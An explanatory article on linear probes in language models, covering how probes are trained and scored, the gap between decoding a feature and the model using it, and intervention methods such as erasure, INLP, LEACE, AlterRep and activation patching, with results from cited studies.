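# What linear probes can and cannot show about the features a language model uses

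## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity predicts some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, a word is a noun, or a statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Probes take little compute to train and work on almost any model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, counts them among the field's most widely used tools. However, a probe may find a property in a model's internal activity even if the model never uses that property to produce its output.

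### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the vector that the layers update at each token position the residual stream. A probe usually takes the value of this vector at one layer, called an activation, as input.

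In symbols, with $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$ and a rescaling step left out:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention's output has been added. Attention copies information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. So attention supplies any information that the activation at the word "great" contains about the words around it.

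In models that generate text, such as the GPT family, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. These models learn by predicting the next token at every position, which would be trivial if that token were already visible, so a mask blocks attention from each position to all later ones. In the sentence "The film was not great, sadly", the activation at "great" can reflect "not", but it is the same whether "sadly" or "luckily" follows. A probe for the verdict of a whole review therefore needs activations from late in the text. BERT and ELMo, the older models used in much of the early probing literature, produce vectors that draw on the sentence in both directions.

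### The probe's score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and $b$ sets where the score $s$ equals zero. Two common ways to find $w$ are logistic regression and the mean difference. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible. The mean difference needs no fitting, because $w$ is just the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones.

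Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, built sentiment probes of both kinds. Their training reviews followed a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with either two positive words in the gaps (incredible, enjoyed) or two negative ones (horrible, hated), and the probes took the activation at the adjective. Real activations are too long to print, but with invented ones of two numbers each the mean-difference probe looks like this:

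| Adjective | Activation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| incredible | (3, 1) | positive | 3 |
| good | (2, 2) | positive | 1 |
| dull | (1, 2) | negative | −1 |
| horrible | (0, 1) | negative | −3 |

The positive examples average (2.5, 1.5) and the negative ones (0.5, 1.5), so $w$ = (2, 0), and $b$ = −3 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. The second number gets no weight because its average is the same in both classes. Suppose a new positive review, "watchable", has the activation (0.5, 2). It scores −2, so the probe wrongly classifies it as negative.

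Researchers usually summarize such scores with AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The five reviews give six pairs of a positive and a negative. All but one pair, "watchable" and "dull", are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. In practice, researchers compute AUROC only on held-out examples. The constant $b$ cancels in every pair, so AUROC measures how well the direction ranks the examples, regardless of the threshold.

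In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues got nearly the same direction from both recipes, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means perfectly aligned), but the recipes aren't guaranteed to agree this closely.

### Decodable, stored, used

Suppose a sentiment probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on new reviews. We might then make at least three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that sentiment is decodable, meaning that the activations predict it on examples the probe has not seen. The AUROC is enough to show this for reviews like those in the test. A stronger claim is that the model stores sentiment as a distinct feature, a single quantity that varies on its own. The strongest is that the model causally uses sentiment, meaning that changing it inside the model changes the output in the way one would expect from the word "sentiment".

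A linear probe can decode a property from a network that has learned nothing about it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes to an untrained image network for handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the network's random features. The network can't have been using a learned concept of digits, because it hadn't been trained. Its random layers had only transformed the pixels in a way that made the digits easier for a linear classifier to separate.

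A linear probe can also decode a feature that the model does not store as a distinct quantity. Suppose a model keeps one tally of praise and another of insults, but no third quantity for the balance. A linear probe can detect sentiment very well by subtracting the second tally from the first. The corresponding direction exists in the model's activation space, but the probe does the subtraction.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that the neurons that hold information about a grammatical attribute overlap with the neurons a model relies on for it, but are not the same. Conversely, a model may depend on a property that a linear probe misses, for instance because the network encodes it non-linearly, so that no single direction tracks it.

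Researchers don't always use separate terms for these claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. By that definition, a probe can only identify a candidate feature. They also describe the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. A probe tests whether a direction measures the concept, but testing whether the direction affects behaviour requires changing the activation.

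### Three ways to intervene

An intervention changes an activation partway through a run and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Three kinds matter for probes. Below, $v$ is a direction of length 1.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Erasure removes whatever component the activation has along it, so that $h$ becomes $h - (v \cdot h)v$. Swapping, which the literature mostly calls activation patching, takes an activation from a run on a different input and puts it in place of the current one. The swap can replace the whole vector, or only the component along $v$:

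$$h \leftarrow h + (v \cdot h_{\text{other}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Tigges and colleagues tried all three on sentiment, in models that are small by present standards. For steering, they gave a model a glowing review to continue and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became more negative while staying more or less coherent. For erasure, they removed the direction while a model classified real one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas, where attention had evidently gathered the sentiment of the preceding words.

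The results of the swaps were more mixed. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component along the logistic-regression direction between a positive and a negative review changed the model's preference for the positive over the negative answer by 71% on the template reviews, at the best layer. On the Treebank reviews, the swap changed the preference by 31% and flipped the answer in only 17% of cases. Swapping along a random direction changed the preference by less than half a percent on both sets of reviews. So the probe had found a direction that affects the output, but on ordinary text that direction accounted for much less than all of the model's preference.

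The conclusion such results support depends on which run the activation is copied from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting an activation from that run into a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the answer to "Rome", the activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. If inserting an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes "Rome" disappear, the activation it replaced was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

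A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose components A and B both feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone has no effect. A null result from one of these tests therefore doesn't show that a component is unused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly looks for a pattern in which patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

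Steering and erasure fit the same scheme. Successful steering shows that moving the activation along $v$ is sufficient to change the output, though the move may have to be much larger than any the model produces by itself. Successful erasure shows that the component along $v$ was necessary. If erasure has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. These conclusions apply only to the prompts, layer and positions tested, and they hold only if the intervention disturbed nothing else, which is often doubtful.

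### From thermometers to control tasks

Researchers were using linear classifiers on word vectors by 2015. In 2016 three groups independently applied them to the intermediate layers of deep networks. Two of the groups worked on language, and the third, Alain and Bengio, worked on images. Alain and Bengio called the classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, placed at many points in a network to measure it without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

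This puzzled them because a layer can only pass on or lose information about the input, yet the labels became easier to predict. Their answer was that deep layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. As an illustration, they printed a picture of a lion beside its raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but only the picture would help someone near the lion recognize it.

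Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task from almost any representation, so high accuracy might reflect the probe's own learning. To measure this, they devised control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for each word type in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. "Cat", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

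On the first layer of ELMo, their linear probe tagged real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise, and even the linear probe memorised a surprising amount.

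Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second-layer probes had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it. The hidden-layer probe also often mislabeled "Systems" in company names as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang guessed that it detected plurality and proper-noun status separately and combined them into a category, much as the imaginary sentiment probe combined its two tallies.

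Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought this was the wrong worry. On their account, probing estimates mutual information, the amount by which the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute the last term directly, but a probe's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy) is never smaller. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. So one should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since much of knowing a language is remembering words.

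Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the vectors, and the vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Representations differ in how easily that information can be extracted, but Pimentel and colleagues left it to others to define "easily". *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offered one measure, which counts the effort of extracting the labels as well as the accuracy of the result.

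Ease of extraction seems the right thing to care about when asking whether a model uses a feature, because the later layers of a transformer can't perfectly extract all the information in an activation. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, and each row of that matrix computes a dot product of the same form as a linear probe's score. The next component could therefore pick up in a single step any information that a linear probe can read, but the probe doesn't show whether any component does so.

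Control tasks can't establish whether a model uses a feature, even if they work as intended, and they may not. They assume that the random labels are unrelated to the representation, so that any accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which made the probe look unselective, contrary to the paper's other evidence.

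Controls remain useful for ruling out shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and position can't explain that difference.

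Neither figure measures whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Computing selectivity requires the activations of one layer, the real labels and the random ones, but not the model's output. Deleting every later layer would leave the model unable to produce text but would not change the probe's selectivity.

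## How can one test whether a model uses a probed direction?

The most direct test is to erase the probed direction and see whether the model's output changes. Erasure replaces $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, where $w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, so the probe then gives every input the same score. In the four invented reviews from the previous section, the mean-difference direction runs along the first number. Erasing it leaves "incredible" and "good" at (0, 1) and (0, 2), and "dull" and "horrible" at (0, 2) and (0, 1). The two classes now occupy the same points, so no linear probe can separate them.

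Erasure worked this cleanly because the direction was the mean difference. Logistic regression often finds a direction at an angle to it, such as (0.8, 0.6). Erasing that direction reduces the distance between the class averages only from 2 to 1.2, and a new probe can still separate all four reviews. If a model still classified them correctly, we couldn't conclude that it ignores sentiment, because it could be using the sentiment information left in the activation.

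### Erasing until no probe succeeds

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with such leftovers by repetition. One trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until the latest probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the whole procedure as a single matrix,

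$$P = I - (R_0 + \dots + R_n)$$

where $R_i$ projects onto the directions that the probe found at step $i$. Each step flattens the activations in a few more directions.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. Amnesic probing erases a property from the activation, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse the model does at its main task. In their first experiment, they erased six properties from BERT's last layer while the input still contained the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

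| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (subject, object etc.) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
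| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing the coarse tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, against about 4 for random directions. The errors were also of the expected kind, with "and", "of" and "a" becoming "rotate", "say" and "final". In a second experiment, which hid the target word from BERT, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. A probe detects phrase boundaries well, yet erasing them from the last layer did not lower accuracy in the first experiment. With the target word hidden, erasing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the starts of phrases and 1.5 for the ends, slightly more than random removal did.

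The drop from 94% to 7% is only weak evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing as many random dimensions lowered accuracy nearly as much, and when the target word was hidden, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%. Elazar and colleagues had decided in advance that a property counts as used only if erasing it does more damage than the random control. By that rule, the hidden-word experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, although the paper lists these labels among the properties that matter for word prediction.

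Even when erasure lowers accuracy more than the random control does, it may have removed something that merely correlates with the property. A word's position in the sentence, for example, correlates with its syntactic function. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to BERT as extra input and retrained its output layer. For every property except dependency labels, accuracy returned to roughly its original level or higher, so the missing labels could explain the drop. The check is lenient, because retraining with the labels improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

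A null result after INLP is also hard to interpret. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers can rebuild the property from information encoded non-linearly. If the experimenter edits only one token position, attention can also bring in the same information from another position. Barez and colleagues list surgical erasure among the assumptions of amnesic probing, and the experiments on BERT show that this assumption may often fail.

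### Erasing with a single formula

Some of INLP's collateral damage is avoidable. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, point out that INLP makes random changes to the activation along the way, and they favour two more targeted methods. Mean projection erases the mean difference, as in the example of the four reviews. The other method, least-squares concept erasure, comes from *LEACE* (2023). For a yes-or-no property it amounts to

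$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the mean difference, $\mu$ is the average of all activations, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. The fraction estimates how far $h$ lies towards the positive class. The formula subtracts that multiple of $\delta$ from $h$, which moves both class averages to $\mu$.

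*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) achieves this with a smaller average squared change. LEACE also needs to remove only one direction for a binary property, whereas INLP removed 22 for the ends of phrases. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is the same as plain projection when the activations average zero and their covariance matrix is the identity, meaning that all the numbers vary equally and are uncorrelated, but activations in real language models don't meet these conditions.

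LEACE guarantees that no linear probe trained on the edited activations can achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance. Suppose three positive examples score 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and three negative examples all score 0. Both classes average 0, but a positive outranks a negative in six of nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. The MLPs in the model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may also be able to use differences between the classes that remain when the averages are equal.

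### Setting the property to another value

One can change a property's value, for example from singular to plural, instead of removing the property. If the model then writes "are" where it would have written "is", the effect is more specific than a general loss of accuracy.

AlterRep, a linear method, reuses the probes that INLP trained. With a single direction, it erases the component along $w$ and adds back one of the same size, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, on the side of the desired value:

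$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w \pm \alpha\,|w \cdot h|\,w$$

If plural examples score higher, the sign is plus for plural and minus for singular. Gradient-based methods instead train a small non-linear network as the probe and adjust the activation until that probe predicts the new value, changing each number in the activation by at most $\varepsilon$. Engineers first developed these procedures to fool image classifiers, and they may also fool a probe without changing anything the model uses.

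An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by changing the output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for activation patching along a direction, which the previous section called swapping, using a toy network with three hidden neurons. On input $x$, the neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals $x$ but has no connection to the output, while the second has a strong connection to the output but is always zero.

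When the network runs on 1, its hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, the same output that patching the third neuron would give. This happens because the disconnected first neuron differs between the two runs, and the patch puts part of that difference into the second neuron, which no real input activates. The direction $v$ therefore appears to carry the input to the output, even though copying the first two neurons in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

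The same thing happens in language models. On a task where a model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching that layer's whole output increased the preference by 8%, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Checking that the edited activation has a normal size doesn't reveal the problem, because the part copied along a direction is never longer than the full difference between the two runs.

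Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting $v$ into the part that the next weights map to zero and the part that affects their output, then patching along the second part alone. If the effect remains, this is evidence against a dormant pathway. In the toy network the effect disappears, because the second neuron is zero in both runs. One can also measure how much each part varies across ordinary inputs. Comparing the effect with that of patching the whole activation is useful too, but not conclusive by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine has a larger effect than patching the whole activation at its site.

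Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. A dormant pathway that reliably changes the output may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model. But it can't help explain how the model produces its answers on ordinary text, because ordinary text never activates it.

### How reliable are the interventions themselves?

Because of these failures, an experimenter needs to know what an intervention did to the activation before interpreting its effect on the output. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on the activation with validation probes, which are not used to design the intervention. It defines three quantities.

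Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target property. Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit and $P^*$ the ideal ones. The distance $d$ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a counterfactual edit, $P^*$ puts all the probability on the new value. For erasure, $P^*$ is uniform over the $k$ possible values, and a factor stretches the scale so that it still runs from 0 to 1:

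$$C_{\text{edit}} = 1 - d(\hat P, P^*) \qquad C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,d(\hat P, P^*)$$

Completeness is 0.9 if the probe assigns 90% probability to "plural" after an edit towards plural, and 0.2 if it still assigns 90% to "singular" after an erasure.

Selectivity measures how well the intervention left other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name is unrelated.) It compares a second validation probe's probabilities for a non-target property before and after the intervention, and divides the distance by $m$, the largest shift that was possible:

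$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\hat P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2CS/(C+S)$. It is low if either one is low, so an intervention that does nothing scores poorly even though it is perfectly selective.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked, such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT had to prefer "locks" to "lock", and did so correctly in 98.6% of cases. The target property was the number of the subject, "boy". The property to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". In the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the results were as follows:

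| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

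RLACE, like INLP, projects out a subspace, but it finds the subspace by training an eraser against a probe. As each method's strength increased, it became more complete but less selective. Counterfactual edits were more complete than erasure in every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. At most strengths, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time.

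The contrast between AlterRep and INLP is striking because both use the same probes. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure itself is the problem. An activation edited to be plural corresponds to a sentence with "boys", but an activation with number erased corresponds to no sentence, because every English noun has grammatical number. The validation probe was not trained on anything like the erased activation, so its output may be arbitrary.

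The scoring also puts erasure at a disadvantage. About 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular. A validation probe that had lost all information about number might reasonably predict that base rate, which would give a completeness of only 0.60 by the formula above. This can't explain all of INLP's shortfall, since INLP scored 0.33, but it makes the gap between erasure and counterfactual edits look larger than it probably is.

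The ranking of methods is not settled either. These numbers come from the preprint. The published version, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), reports that non-linear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear" ones, and its abstract no longer includes the weakness of erasure among the main findings. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to the final layers of two newer models but did not test erasure. On the Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 for two gradient methods. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, AlterRep scored 0.49 and both gradient methods scored 0.61.

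Khorasani and colleagues' own method edits the activation without a probe, by moving it in whichever direction most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". It reached reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.89 on the same sentences. The method is an attractive way to control the model, but it can't test whether the model uses a probed direction, because it picks its direction for its effect on the output.

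### Controls

The minimum control for erasure is to remove the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. But a probe's directions may carry much more of the activation's variation than random ones do, in which case erasing them would do more damage whatever property they encode. A stricter comparison adjusts the strength of each intervention until the side effects match, for instance until both worsen the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, and then compares the effects on the behaviour of interest. The same logic applies when comparing a direction found for detection with one found for steering.

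The validation probe needs its own training data. Khorasani and colleagues divide their examples into three parts, one for fitting the intervention, one for training the validation probes and one for the final test. In the validation data, the target must also be independent of the properties that should stay fixed. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences with a noun between the subject and verb, that noun was plural for about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. A probe trained on such data could partly infer the subject's number from the intervening noun, and would then misjudge both completeness and selectivity. Canby and colleagues therefore trained their validation probes on a subsample in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent.

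A separate validation probe is most useful when the intervention doesn't change the model's output. If the probe still reads the old value, the intervention failed, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether the model uses the property. If the probe reads the new value, the model probably doesn't use the property at that layer and position, although it may still read a copy from somewhere else.

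## Do models use everything that probes can read?

Models probably don't use everything that probes can read, but most of the experiments show only that a model can do without a particular direction at a particular layer. Some of the early evidence came from image networks. *Much Easier Said Than Done* studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, and found only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes pick out and the neurons whose removal harms the network.

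### Brackets

Testing whether a model uses a variable is easier when we know exactly which variables the task involves. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, therefore trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). One variable is depth, the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. Another is distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. A third is the top of the stack, the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which determines which closing bracket may come next.

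The models had two layers with one attention head each. The basic task had 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and the harder variants had up to 40 types and 18 levels. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on brackets that close at least 10 positions after they open. The models scored at least 98.2% on the basic task and above 99.8% on the harder variants.

A linear probe on the second layer's output predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 in the basic model with 64-number activations. In the harder variants, it explained 71% to 89% of the variation in depth. Yet erasing the depth direction cost the harder variants no accuracy at all. Distance was much less readable, with a correlation of only 0.35. Erasing the directions that encode it also did little harm at first, and always less than erasing random ones:

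| Directions erased (of 64) | Change in accuracy, distance directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

For the top of the stack, Sharma and colleagues intervened on attention instead. When the model has to close a bracket, attention in the second layer puts about 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. If the weight were spread evenly over all positions, that bracket would get less than 2%. In the harder variants, blocking this link lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

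This large contrast compares two different interventions. Sharma and colleagues also erased the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream, where a probe identifies the right bracket every time. This had a much smaller effect than blocking the link, even though the bracket's type can reach the output only through the residual stream once attention has fetched it. Erasure therefore seems to understate the importance even of a variable that the model certainly uses.

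The accuracy measure also favours the top of the stack, because it tests only which type of bracket closes, and that doesn't depend on depth. Depth matters for other predictions, since a sequence can end only at depth 0, and at the maximum depth the next token has to be a closing bracket. A model that lost track of depth might get these predictions wrong without lowering its reported accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to show where the model retrieves the bracket's type. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then restored activations from the original run at the closing position. Restoring them before the second layer's attention had essentially no effect, which shows that the closing position had not yet received the bracket's type. Restoring them afterwards repaired every answer, but this result is less informative. As they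 note, the repair is automatic, because nothing after that point brings in information from other positions.

### Not necessary, or not used?

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues qualify their result, concluding that attention probably does use the decoded directions to compute how much weight each position gets. An attention head multiplies the activation at the current position by one matrix to get a query, $q = W_Q h$, and the activation at each earlier position by another to get a key, $k = W_K h$. The dot product of query and key determines the earlier position's weight. Sharma and colleagues mapped the probed directions through these matrices and removed the resulting subspace from the queries and keys. The weight on the right bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32.

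This test probably overstates the role of those directions. If $P$ projects onto the probed directions, the query splits into two parts:

$$q = W_Q P h + W_Q (I - P) h$$

Erasure from the residual stream removes only the first term. The intervention on queries removes that term and any part of the second term that lies in the same subspace. The appendix also doesn't compare the result with removing random subspaces, which did a lot of damage in the residual stream.

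The appendix gives good reason not to conclude that a model doesn't use certain directions just because erasing them doesn't reduce its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last layer. If they also erased the directions there, the erasure came too late to affect the model's attention patterns, and it shows only that the model's output didn't depend on those directions at that point.

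They also trained the same architecture on template sentences with a subject, up to three intervening phrases and a final slot for the verb, such as "The key to the cabinets ___". The model had to make the verb agree with "key", whether the other nouns were singular or plural. Its accuracy was 99.2% to 99.4% across four training runs. In three runs, blocking the second layer's link from the verb slot to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers.

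This replicates the finding that a single attention link matters, but it is little evidence that the model ignores decodable variables. The probe for the subject's number was at least 99% accurate, and the model clearly needs that number. A probe for the count of intervening nouns failed on out-of-distribution sentences, but the paper reports no result for erasing the count.

Other small models do depend on probed directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that erasing the probed direction lowered a transformer's performance on Dyck-2, a bracket language, by about 64%. Erasing control directions, matched to remove a comparable amount of the activation, had almost no effect. Erasing the probed direction still failed to remove the property itself.

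### Tracing what feeds the probe

One can also trace backwards from the probe and from the output, and compare the components that contribute to each. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a harassment report quoting a toxic message, followed by "The platform". A probe may detect toxicity in the activations, although the likely next word, "removed", isn't toxic.

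Palit and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs as sums of a few features from a large learned set. Each active feature adds a known vector to the residual stream, so researchers can estimate its contribution to any number computed later from the stream. Researchers usually trace contributions to the next token's score, but Palit and colleagues also traced contributions to the score of a mean-difference probe. They then switched off the features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the next token's score, or to both. The percentages in the table show how often this changed the most likely next token, across 50 prompts per concept.

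| Concept | Original probe score | Probe-only features off | Token-only features off | Shared features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The reasoning scores start below zero, so a move towards zero means the signal weakened. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate circuits to represent a concept internally and to produce text.

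That conclusion seems too strong. The probe-only features were selected because tracing found no important contribution from them to the next token, so it's unsurprising that removing them rarely changed it. Those ablations are a useful check on the tracing, but the shared features matter more for judging how separate the circuits are. For every concept except sentiment, switching off the shared features changed the probe's score more than switching off the probe-only ones. Much of what the probe reads therefore comes from features that also contribute to the output.

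The next token is also a poor measure of whether a model uses a concept. Toxicity might affect a refusal several words later without changing the next word, and the next word might change for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The same broad pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, but the truthfulness probe there was only 55.2% accurate, so its result is weak evidence.

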